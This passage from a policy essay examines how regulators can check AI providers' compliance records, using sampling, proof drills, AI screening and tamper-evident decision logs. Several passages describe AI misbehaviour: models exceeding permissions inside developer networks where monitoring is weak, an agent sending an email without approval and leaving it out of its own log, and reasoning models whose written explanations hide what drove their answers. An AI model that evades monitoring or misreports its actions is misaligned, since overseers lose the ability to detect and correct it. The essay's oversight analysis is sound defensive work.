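All three cases involved an outside organisation's systems, so somebody other than OpenAI had a chance to notice, just as an employer reports a Danish clerk's wages. If a model exceeds its permissions inside its developer's own network, the developer's monitoring may be the only way to discover it. In a test at Anthropic, METR found weaknesses in such monitoring that the company had not known about, and it has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. A developer with weak monitoring could therefore report every incident it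 knows about and still leave out those its monitoring did not detect.

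## How a small regulator can check what it receives

An authority that can't check everything its providers report can check selectively. Officials first have to find out which providers owe them records, whether those records are complete, and which providers could do the most harm. They can then read some files closely, ask for the evidence behind important claims, compare those claims with what outsiders know, and act when a provider doesn't improve.

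AI regulators have little experience of checking providers' records so far, but Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has done much of this work with social media. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to visit, the risk that children will encounter other content that could harm them. *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reviews the 104 records Ofcom obtained in the first year. Ofcom is far larger than most AI authorities, but its staff had to do the same kind of reading.

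### Who owes a record

A list that providers fill in themselves will leave out anyone who doesn't know about the law or ignores it. New York City's government has this problem with the list of its own AI tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that some of the city's risk assessments also take place only on a "consultative or voluntary basis".

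Officials can estimate how many tools are missing from a database by comparing it with a second list. Suppose an official database contains 1,200 hiring tools, and a survey of employers finds 300, of which 180 are in the database. The database holds 60% of the tools that employers named. If it holds the same share of all tools, there are about 2,000 in total, and about 800 are unregistered. The true total is probably higher, because well-known tools are more likely than obscure ones to appear on both lists. The survey also gives officials the names of 120 unregistered tools to ask about.

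Providers that consider themselves exempt should still have to leave a record. In Britain, online services had until April 2025 to assess and record whether children were likely to use them, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme to monitor if services are meeting their children's risk assessment duties*. A written reason is often easy to check. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than four million documentation pages on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, and found nine where owners disputed whether the EU's AI Act applied. One owner argued that a model had used too little computing power to count as general-purpose, but mistakenly attributed the threshold to the Act. It came from non-binding Commission guidelines. An official could correct this mistake by email, but would not have known about it without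 the written record.

### Blank fields and low ratings

Checking for missing sections takes little skill. *Lessons in online safety*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that in 69 of the 104 British records, the platform had not named the person responsible for the assessment. A clerk or a simple program can find such a gap. The name matters because an official with a question needs somebody to ask. Public documents can have similar gaps. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study of 11,682 popular dataset pages on Hugging Face, only 3.5% of which described the source of the data. But providers soon learn to fill in every field, and a complete file can still contain false information.

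Officials then have to decide whom to examine first, and providers' own risk ratings are a poor guide. No platform rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm or depression, according to *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), a briefing by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that wants stricter enforcement. One major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it considered. Platforms have an incentive to understate risk because those that identify greater risks must take more safety measures. German banks had a similar incentive when they underestimated how many borrowers would default.

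A regulator does better to rank providers by facts they can't easily distort, such as how many people a system affects, how much damage a wrong result does, and whether anyone has reported an incident. In its second year, Ofcom concentrated on the largest and riskiest services. In *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026), it announced binding requests to 30 providers for more than 70 assessments, covering 43 services. A regulator should also reserve some examinations, perhaps a fifth, for providers it picks at random. Otherwise low-ranked providers know they won't be examined, and the regulator never learns whether its ranking works.

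### How many hours there are

The illustrative figures below assume that each official works 1,600 hours a year and spends all of them examining providers, which no real official does. The first authority has 36 staff, the same number as the AI Office's enforcement unit, and an assumed 30 providers to oversee. The second is an imaginary national authority.

| | Frontier unit | National authority |
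|---|---|---|
| Staff | 36 | 5 |
| Hours a year | 57,600 | 8,000 |
| What it oversees | 30 providers | 2,000 high-risk systems |
| Hours for each | 1,920 | 4 |

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about 1,100 hours, equivalent to two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks. The frontier unit would therefore have time for one investigation of that size at each provider every year, with some left for reading. It would do better to divide its time unevenly. If it spent three-quarters of its hours on the five developers with the most capable models, each would get 8,640 hours, the work of five to six full-time officials. That is roughly a third of the team that the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest American banks, but it would allow regular tests, visits and interviews. The other 25 providers would get 576 hours each.

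Four hours may not be enough to read one file. Ofcom's first-year records ran to more than 10,000 pages, averaging nearly 100 each, and reading one at three minutes a page would take almost five hours. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a compliance assessment under the EU's AI Act can take up to two and a half days. At 20 hours per assessment, five officials could assess 400 systems a year. They would reach each system once in five years, by which time the provider might have replaced it several times. A regulator may therefore be able to examine a few frontier developers directly, but one responsible for thousands of high-risk systems can examine only a sample.

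### How many files to read

Suppose 5% of the files contain a serious defect and the reader recognises every defect. The chance that *n* randomly chosen files are all sound is 0.95ⁿ. This falls just below 5% at 59 files, so a reader who checks 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one defective file. The required sample size is nearly the same whether the authority holds 2,000 files or 20,000.

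In practice, readers miss some defects. New York City's department found one problem in companies' audits where the state comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones, which suggests that the department recognised about 6% of them. If a reader recognises a share *r* of defects, each file has only a 0.05 × *r* chance of producing a finding.

| Share of defects the reader recognises | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding nothing in 59 files |
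|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 5% |
| 50% | 119 | 22% |
| 25% | 239 | 48% |
| 6% | About 1,000 | 84% |

The 6% is rough, because some of the 17 may not have been violations and the comptroller's staff may have missed others. But a clean result from a weak reader is clearly poor evidence that the files are sound. The reader in the last row would usually find nothing in 59 files, even though about three of them would be defective on average.

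Skilled readers also save time. An expert who spends 20 hours on each of 59 files needs 1,180 hours. To have the same chance of finding a defect, a weak reader who spends four hours on each file must read 1,000 files, which takes 4,000 hours, or half the national authority's year. An authority can measure its readers' skill by slipping in files with known faults or by having two people read the same files independently.

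### Whether AI can do the reading

AI models can read thousands of files quickly, so they could remove much of the shortage of readers if they recognised enough defects. Marino and colleagues tested how well models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. Real technical documentation is rarely public, so they had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of documentation for imaginary high-risk systems, with uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. The model described a system, planned whether and how the system would break one of five articles of the Act, and then wrote the excerpt. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

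Three people with legal training, from a team of six, scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely to comply). Ten AI models then did the same. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa was 0.86, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.65 on a different measure), and they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 to one excerpt about credit scoring. The model therefore matched the middle of a range of opinions, which may not always be the right answer.

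Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. For a regulator, scoring too high is worse than scoring too low, because nobody follows up on a file that has passed. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh, it became less lenient, but its scores matched the experts' less well on the other measures.

Those models are now well behind the best available, and a newer test suggests that current ones answer questions about the law well. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight AI systems 110 questions about the Act. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a simple tool for looking up passages, met about 95% of the marking criteria, though it missed at least one criterion on roughly one question in ten. Only two of the five specialist products beat its overall score,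 which also counted speed and brevity.

Knowing the law doesn't help a reader find what a provider has left out. Marino and colleagues wrote the faults into their excerpts, whereas the hiring company's file did not mention the missing applications. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that automated checking is inevitable, but they accept that a program without all the relevant facts may pass a system that breaks the law. The program needs complete, current and verifiable information. They say that checking a provider's information without direct access to what it describes is an open problem.

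The tools that companies use to check their own compliance are limited. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, mostly online questionnaires. Ten covered whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the main duties for high-risk systems, such as data governance, logging and human oversight. The researchers saw no tool check whether a user's description of a system was complete and consistent.

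One chatbot in the study classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer after the user objected. The new answer was better, but a provider could also push for a worse one. Virgolin and colleagues found that their systems gave more stable answers when a scripted user warned them that their answers might contain errors. Even so, officials should not accept a checker's report as evidence of compliance, since it depends on what the provider typed in.

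An authority could use an AI model to screen the files and pick out the hundred weakest for officials to read. Officials could also read a random sample of the files the model passed, to see how many defects it misses. They would have to keep the model and its instructions secret, because a provider that knew them could rewrite its file until it passed.

### When AI also writes the files

The same technology makes plausible paperwork easy to produce, and AIReg-Bench is evidence of this. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model even in 2025, wrote the excerpts. The experts judged how closely each one resembled something a large company in Europe might give its compliance assessor, and their median score was 4 out of 5. The study included no real files for comparison, which limits the result. The researchers also had to refine their instructions repeatedly, because simpler ones produced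 faults that were too obvious. But they have published their code, so producing another thousand excerpts would now take little effort.

Large companies may already be moving this way. Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), a letter to Ofcom from a group of charities and experts, cites internal documents obtained by the American broadcaster NPR, which indicated that Meta intended to use AI to produce 90% of its risk assessments, including some on child safety. Meta denied using AI to make decisions about risk (Figueiredo, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*, 2025). Ofcom replied that the staff who complete, review and approve an assessment must sign it. It later said that AI may help with the work if humans remain accountable (MLex, *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*).

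A signature makes somebody responsible for an assessment but doesn't prove that they checked it. Tao and colleagues expect inaccuracies to become harder to detect as professional-sounding documents become easier to produce. They have not measured this, but it seems likely. Officials could once treat a well-written file as weak evidence that a competent person had spent time on it, but they no longer can.

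### Asking for the evidence behind a claim

A company can invent a description of a test much more easily than 10,000 consistent test results. Officials can therefore learn a lot by asking for the material behind one important claim. In the hiring case, they could have asked how many old applications the company had, how many it used in its test, and why it left out the rest. Honest answers would have revealed the missing applications. These questions take minutes to write and would suit almost any system that a provider tests on past data.

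The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes a standard request of this kind. The essay's author, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, borrows the idea from cybersecurity exercises. In a proof drill, a company has to reconstruct one recent case that AI influenced, within a set time, from records that an outsider can check. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses and would adjust the limit to the risk. For a rejected job applicant, the company would have to produce four things:

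- **What happened:** the application, the score, the rejection and any change a recruiter made, all with times.
- **What was running:** the version of the model, its instructions and main settings, and the approval for any important change.
- **What the result relied on:** the main inputs and where they came from.
- **Who was responsible:** the person in charge of review, the checks they made, how the tool was performing at the time, and any changes the company made afterwards.

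Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that uses AI to sort customer complaints. The firm can show a reviewer its ethics statement and governance chart, but it has no record of why it gave one safety complaint a low priority. He would treat the missing record as a weakness to repair and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

The drill suits an authority with only a few hours for each system, because the company does most of the work. But Bouzoukas reports no trial results, so nobody yet knows how many companies would fail. Officials should choose the case themselves, since a company would pick one with good records. One case is also a very small sample. A company that can reconstruct 80% of its cases has an 80% chance of passing a drill on one case, but only an 11% chance of passing one that requires it to reconstruct all ten of ten cases.

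A company could pass every drill and still treat applicants unfairly, because the drill tests only whether the records exist and are consistent. An official who held the rejected applicant's file could check the effect of the career break by removing it and asking the company to score the application again. How the company protects its logs determines whether it could have altered the file beforehand.

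Providers could also supply evidence that a computer can check. The US government already requires this for the security of cloud services it approves, using a format called OSCAL. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) extends the format to AI. A compliance officer writes down each test and its required result. Software then runs the tests while engineers train the model, and saves the results with digital fingerprints of the data and the model. One of the researchers works for a company that develops this software.

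A trial of this format used a credit-scoring model and 1,000 German loan records. In the training data, the ratio between the sexes was 0.82, above the minimum of 0.80. The ratio between age groups was 0.29, below the minimum of 0.50, and the software could have stopped the training then. With 2,000 files in this format, an official could list every failed or missing test in minutes.

The provider still chooses the tests and the limits. The format does not require age to meet the same standard as sex. It has a field for the reason behind each limit, but an official would have to judge that reason. Definitions also matter, because the researchers report separate rates for men and women that give a ratio of 0.79, which would have failed the test for sex. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.9 would have passed, because the software would have run the same test on the same incomplete data.

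### What people outside the provider know

Outsiders can gather evidence that contradicts a company's file without seeing the file. While platforms were preparing their assessments of risks to children, the Molly Rose Foundation studied the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to a 15-year-old's account. It found that more than 95% contained harmful material about suicide, self-harm or depression. This is evidence of what the recommendation systems can do, but not of what the average child sees. A survey the charity cites is more useful for that, and found that more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had encountered such material, or content about eating disorders, on six of the largest sites in the previous week. An official with that figure has good reason to ask a platform that rated its risk as "low" how it reached that rating.

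Complaints cost little to collect, but most of the comptroller's test calls in New York were misrouted. Any authority could test its own complaint line in an afternoon. It should also be careful about ranking providers by the number of complaints, since a company that tells applicants about its software will probably receive more complaints than one that hides it.

Incident reports are more useful when two parties have to report the same event. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority, and the provider has its own duty to report. If an employer reports a fault in a hiring tool and the provider doesn't, officials know whom to question. This check fails if both have a reason not to report.

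Whistleblowers can tell officials which document to demand. The letter to Ofcom about Meta relied on internal documents rather than the company's filings. A tip may be wrong or incomplete, but an authority with formal powers can check it with one request.

The public has been a weak monitor of AI so far, even where it can inspect the products. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than a million discussions on Hugging Face and found 41 about the EU's AI Act. In 15 of them, someone alleged a violation. One user started ten of those 15. Other users reported that person as spam in three cases, and the owners of the models or data hid two of the discussions. Four of the remaining five were about licences and copyright. The researchers counted only discussions that named the Act, so they would have missed a complaint that just called a model biased. They also stopped collecting data only a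 month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Even so, an authority that relied on this community for leads would have had very few.

### When a provider does not improve

Ofcom mostly began by talking to the platforms. It told 11 of them that it had serious concerns about their assessments, and all of them sent revised versions or more information. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* records that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was given a short final period to fix its assessment and avoid a formal investigation. Snap sent a new version on 1 December 2025, and Ofcom found significant changes and closed the matter. Ofcom says Snapchat must now introduce a broad range of safety measures to match the risks it has identified. Ofcom has also fined several companies that failed to answer its information requests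 properly.

A small authority could copy this approach, because a letter and a second reading cost far less than an investigation. The Molly Rose Foundation thinks Ofcom was too soft. It argues that by asking only five platforms to reconsider their risk ratings, Ofcom accepted most of the others. The revisions are good evidence that companies respond when a regulator reads their files and names a fault, but Ofcom would have to measure separately whether children see less harmful material.

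Companies will take the letters seriously only if something worse can follow. If the national authority with 8,000 hours reserves 2,000 for full examinations, at 200 hours each, it can carry out ten a year. If 60 providers ignore its letters, each has a one-in-six chance of an examination, and many may decide to wait. The authority could instead rank the 60 by risk and tell the first ten that it will examine them unless they correct their files by a certain date. When one does, the next provider on the list takes its place, so the capacity for ten examinations can put pressure on many more than ten companies.

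## What decision logs can and cannot prove

A proof drill depends on the company's decision logs. A system usually writes its log as it runs, so the log avoids some of the faults of self-reports. When German banks estimated risk, they knew what they would gain from a low estimate. A lender's software, by contrast, records a refusal in March before anyone knows the applicant will complain in November. But the lender or its software supplier may be able to edit the entry once the complaint arrives.

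### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page shows that the Act mostly states what the logs are for. They must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and check how it works when deployers use it.

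The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with photographs of suspects. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool or a credit model must decide for itself which fields to log.

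Under Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep their logs with the documents that financial law requires. Who controls a log depends partly on where the software runs. If the hiring tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably has the logs, and the employer may be unable to give them to a rejected applicant who asks.

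These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, which is December 2027 for AI used in hiring and credit. The European Parliament and Council's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left all three articles unchanged. But it lets the Commission limit the providers' duties for AI in products such as medical devices, if the law on those products gives equivalent protection.

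Technical standards should eventually supply more detail. The two main international standards bodies are developing ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging capabilities and a common structure for the data, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Voting on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), ended in February 2026. The standard had reached its final draft by June, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists it as still at that stage in September.

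The European standards bodies are building their own standard on top of the international one. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the AI Act. Providers that follow the European standard will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. The May 2026 draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers choosing which events to log, reconsidering that choice over time, and protecting the logs. It isn't specific to any sector, so a lender will probably still have to decide which facts about a loan to record.

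### A refused loan

Suppose a bank rejects a woman's application for a €12,000 loan in March 2028, based on its credit model's recommendation. She complains in November, and an official who has never seen the system has to reconstruct the decision. The log entry should contain at least six things.

| Field | Entry | What the official can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 10:02:14 | Whether the bank refused her before or after it changed its lending rules that afternoon |
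| System version | Model 4.2, pass mark 450 | Which model to test, and whether her score was a fail |
| Input | Income of €2,900 a month, debts of €6,000, one missed payment | Whether the model had the right facts about her |
| Output | Score of 412, advice to refuse | Whether the model or a loan officer was against the loan |
| Human action | Officer 17 opened the case at 10:05:10 and confirmed the refusal at 10:05:14 | Whether anyone reviewed the model's advice |
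| Later changes | 20 March: credit bureau withdrew the missed payment; no new score | Whether the bank learned of a mistake and let the refusal stand |

The full entry shows the official that the missed payment was an error, that the credit bureau corrected it 17 days later, and that the bank did not score her again. He can ask the bank to run model 4.2 without the missed payment. If her score rises to 468, the error caused the refusal. Without the input field, the refusal would seem to result from an ordinary low score. If the entry left out only the later changes, the official would know that the bank had used a wrong fact but not that it had received the correction.

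The version number is useful only if the bank has kept that version of the model. It should also be linked to records of the training run and datasets that produced the model. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving each of these an identifier, which would let the official trace a suspicious model to the data behind it.

The four seconds between opening the case and confirming the refusal suggest that the officer did not read it. Many logs would not record this gap. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual fields, such as inputs, outputs, versions and errors, are insufficient when people and AI make decisions together. Many serious failures come from how people delegate work to the system and oversee it. If the log contained only "confirmed by officer 17", a careful review and an automatic confirmation would look the same.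 Even a ten-minute gap would not prove that the officer had understood the case.

### Making later changes visible

The official also needs to know that the bank did not edit the entry after the complaint arrived. One cryptographic way to check this starts with a hash, a kind of fingerprint for data. A standard formula, SHA-256, turns an entry of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same entry always gives the same hash, but changing the score from 412 to 413 gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to write a different entry with the same hash.

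If the bank stored a separate hash beside each entry, it could edit the entry and replace the hash. A hash chain makes this harder, because each hash also covers the one before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, the number *n*, contents of entry *n*)

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, links log entries in a hash chain, so each entry's hash depends on the one before it. If somebody changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and repairing it changes every later hash too. A program can recompute the chain from the beginning and report where it first breaks and whether an entry is missing or altered.

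But a bank that controls the whole log can edit entry 500 and recompute everything after it in a few seconds. The new chain would have no breaks, so the official could detect the change only by comparing the chain with a hash that somebody outside the bank had kept.

Chains are also an awkward way to prove that a log contains one particular entry. In a log of a million entries, the official might need up to a million later hashes, or 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree needs far fewer because it combines hashes in pairs. Take a log with four entries, A, B, C and D:

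1. The bank hashes each entry.
2. It hashes A's and B's hashes together to get AB, and C's and D's to get CD.
3. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single value, the root.

To prove that C is in the log, the bank gives the official entry C, the hash of D, and AB. The official hashes C, combines that hash with D's to get CD, and then combines CD with AB. If the result matches the root, C is in the log exactly as the bank supplied it. The official never sees A, B or D, which may concern other customers.

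Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Four entries need two hashes and eight need three. Proving that a log of 1,048,576 entries includes the refused loan takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The bank must send the root, perhaps every night, to an outside party such as the regulator, a public log or a timestamping service. *Mandato* (2026), another design for AI agents, proposes timestamps from a provider that meets the EU's rules on electronic signatures. Those rules would give the timestamped roots a legal presumption of integrity, so anyone who disputed their integrity would have to produce evidence.

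In November, the official's program rebuilds the root for 3 March from the entry and the 20 hashes, and compares it with the root the bank lodged that night. A match shows that the bank has not changed the entry since lodging the root. The bank could still have edited the entry earlier that day, so lodging a root every hour would give better protection.

This takes a small authority very little storage or staff time. If 2,000 systems each sent one root a day, the authority would receive about 23 megabytes a year, no more than a few photographs. Nobody would have to read it until there was a dispute.

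### How websites already do this

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees to protect websites for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates. Engineers at Google then began to design public logs for certificates. Anyone can check that a log contains a certificate and that its operator has only added entries. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request.

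*Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for the actions of AI agents, notes that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates. It also cites an earlier logging design that needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events. So the size of AI logs is unlikely to stop regulators from using this method.

Under Certificate Transparency, major browsers reject certificates that arrive without evidence of logging, so a criminal who keeps a false certificate out of the logs can't do much with it. AI logs lack this advantage because a decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, takes effect even if the bank doesn't log it.

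AI regulators could gain the same advantage for some actions. A payment system could require proof of a log entry before it lets an AI agent transfer money. Refusals are harder because there is no transfer to block. But a bank that turns down an application could print the hash of the log entry in its refusal letter. The applicant, or a consumer group acting for her, could then ask the bank to prove that the entry was in its log. If many customers had such letters, it would be risky for the bank to leave entries out.

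### Events that never reach the log

A Merkle tree can show that somebody changed a log entry, but not that an event was never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, guarantees the integrity of the events it records but explicitly does not aim to guarantee completeness. *Mandato*, however, states that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the company. That can be true only of actions that pass through Mandato's own checks. If an agent can act without going through them, its log can omit those actions even if nobody has altered it.

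Zhao proves that a log alone cannot show that an agent left nothing out of it. Suppose an agent has sent two emails, A and B, both with a person's approval. In one history, it sent nothing else. In another, it also sent C without approval and left C out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same conclusion about both and would be wrong about one of them. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they match the log in either case.

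Zhao also describes an imaginary firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The agent logs what it sends, a permissions server logs each approval, and a mail gateway logs each delivery.

- For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the approval came first.
- For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the permissions server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim.
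- For another, the agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Nobody can tell whether a person approved the email. Zhao would report the lost log as a fault but would not accuse the firm of breaking its policy.
- Finally, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account.

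An auditor can therefore disprove such a claim with one bad email, but can confirm it only with evidence that no email is missing. To provide that evidence, Zhao recommends a second record that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter. Auditors would compare the two records, looking for logged events that did not happen and real events that nobody logged.

Zhao reports an experiment from *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The test is small, but the difference is large and fits the argument.

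The EU's AI Act doesn't require a second record, although many companies could obtain one. A credit bureau, for example, has a record of each time a bank requests an applicant's credit history. If the bureau counts 1,040 requests in a week and the bank's log has 1,000 decisions, the official can ask about the other 40. Some applicants will have withdrawn, but the bank should be able to name them. The Danish tax authority gets the same advantage from employers' reports. A second record could also help a company find failures it hasn't noticed. Anthropic might have found the gap in its weapons filters sooner by comparing the number of conversations with the number that the filters had checked.

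A second copy that the same company controls is much less useful. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if a company runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the company, even if the log allows additions but no deletions.

The hash would also protect a false entry, such as the bank's software recording the applicant's income as €1,900 when she earns €2,900. Comparing the log with her payslip would reveal the mistake, but only if the log includes her income, so the choice of fields matters as much here as it did for the hiring tool.

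### Why the model decided as it did

The refused applicant will probably want to know why she scored 412, but she can't learn that from the entry alone. Her low income, her debts and the missed payment could each have been decisive. The official can find out more by rerunning the same version of the model with one fact changed, as the examiner did with the hiring tool. This works best when the model always gives the same score for the same input.

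Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the official would have to repeat the test. Suppose a model rejects an application in 70 of 100 runs with a career break and in 40 of 100 runs without one. The career break makes rejection more likely, though nobody can be sure it caused any particular rejection. The log should include the model's full instructions and settings, because a small change in either can alter the result.

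Some companies might log the model's own explanation instead, but that may not give the real reason for the decision. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. But an official who reads "refused because of high debts" still shouldn't assume the debts were the cause without testing whether lower debts change the answer.

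### Retention, privacy, secrets and volume

Six months is a short time to keep evidence. A woman whom the hiring tool rejects in March may not hear until November that other women had the same experience, and by then the logs may be gone. The AI Office will have five years to penalise breaches involving the AI systems it supervises, so companies could easily delete the logs before it acts. It can order companies to keep data and documents it needs, but this helps only if the order arrives before the company deletes them. Requiring companies to keep logs of refusals for longer would be a simple improvement, though it would somewhat reduce privacy.

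Companies also have to be able to find their logs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies. But they often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs.

Data protection law pushes companies to delete personal data, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids the conflict by storing the personal details separately in encrypted form and hashing only a fingerprint of them into the chain. When the retention period ends, the software erases the details and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains intact and still proves that the decision took place and what its outcome was. But nobody can then reconstruct the reasons for the decision unless the applicant has kept her own copy of the details.

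Hashing personal data does not automatically make it anonymous. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. Designers can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it, and deleting that number when they delete the data.

An official can't easily test a log for racial bias if it doesn't contain the applicants' race. The 2026 amendment lets companies use data on race to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. An investigator who arrives later may have to rely on the company's account of its test.

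Companies may object that logs would reveal trade secrets, such as the instructions they give a model or the weight of each factor in a credit score. A Merkle proof limits what they have to disclose, since the official sees only one entry and a list of hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts the contents by default and lets a company reveal events one at a time. These methods protect secrets in the rest of the log, but the official may need to see the secret in the disputed entry to understand the decision. The AI Act already requires authorities to keep such information confidential, which answers the objection better than leaving the information out of the log.

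Most high-risk systems produce decision logs that are easy to store. A million loan decisions at 5 kilobytes each would take up 5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. AI agents produce much longer logs because one task can involve thousands of steps. Reading these logs is harder than storing them, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. An official who wants to check a single decision can ignore most of the log, but one who suspects that an agent did something nobody has reported may not know which entries to read first.
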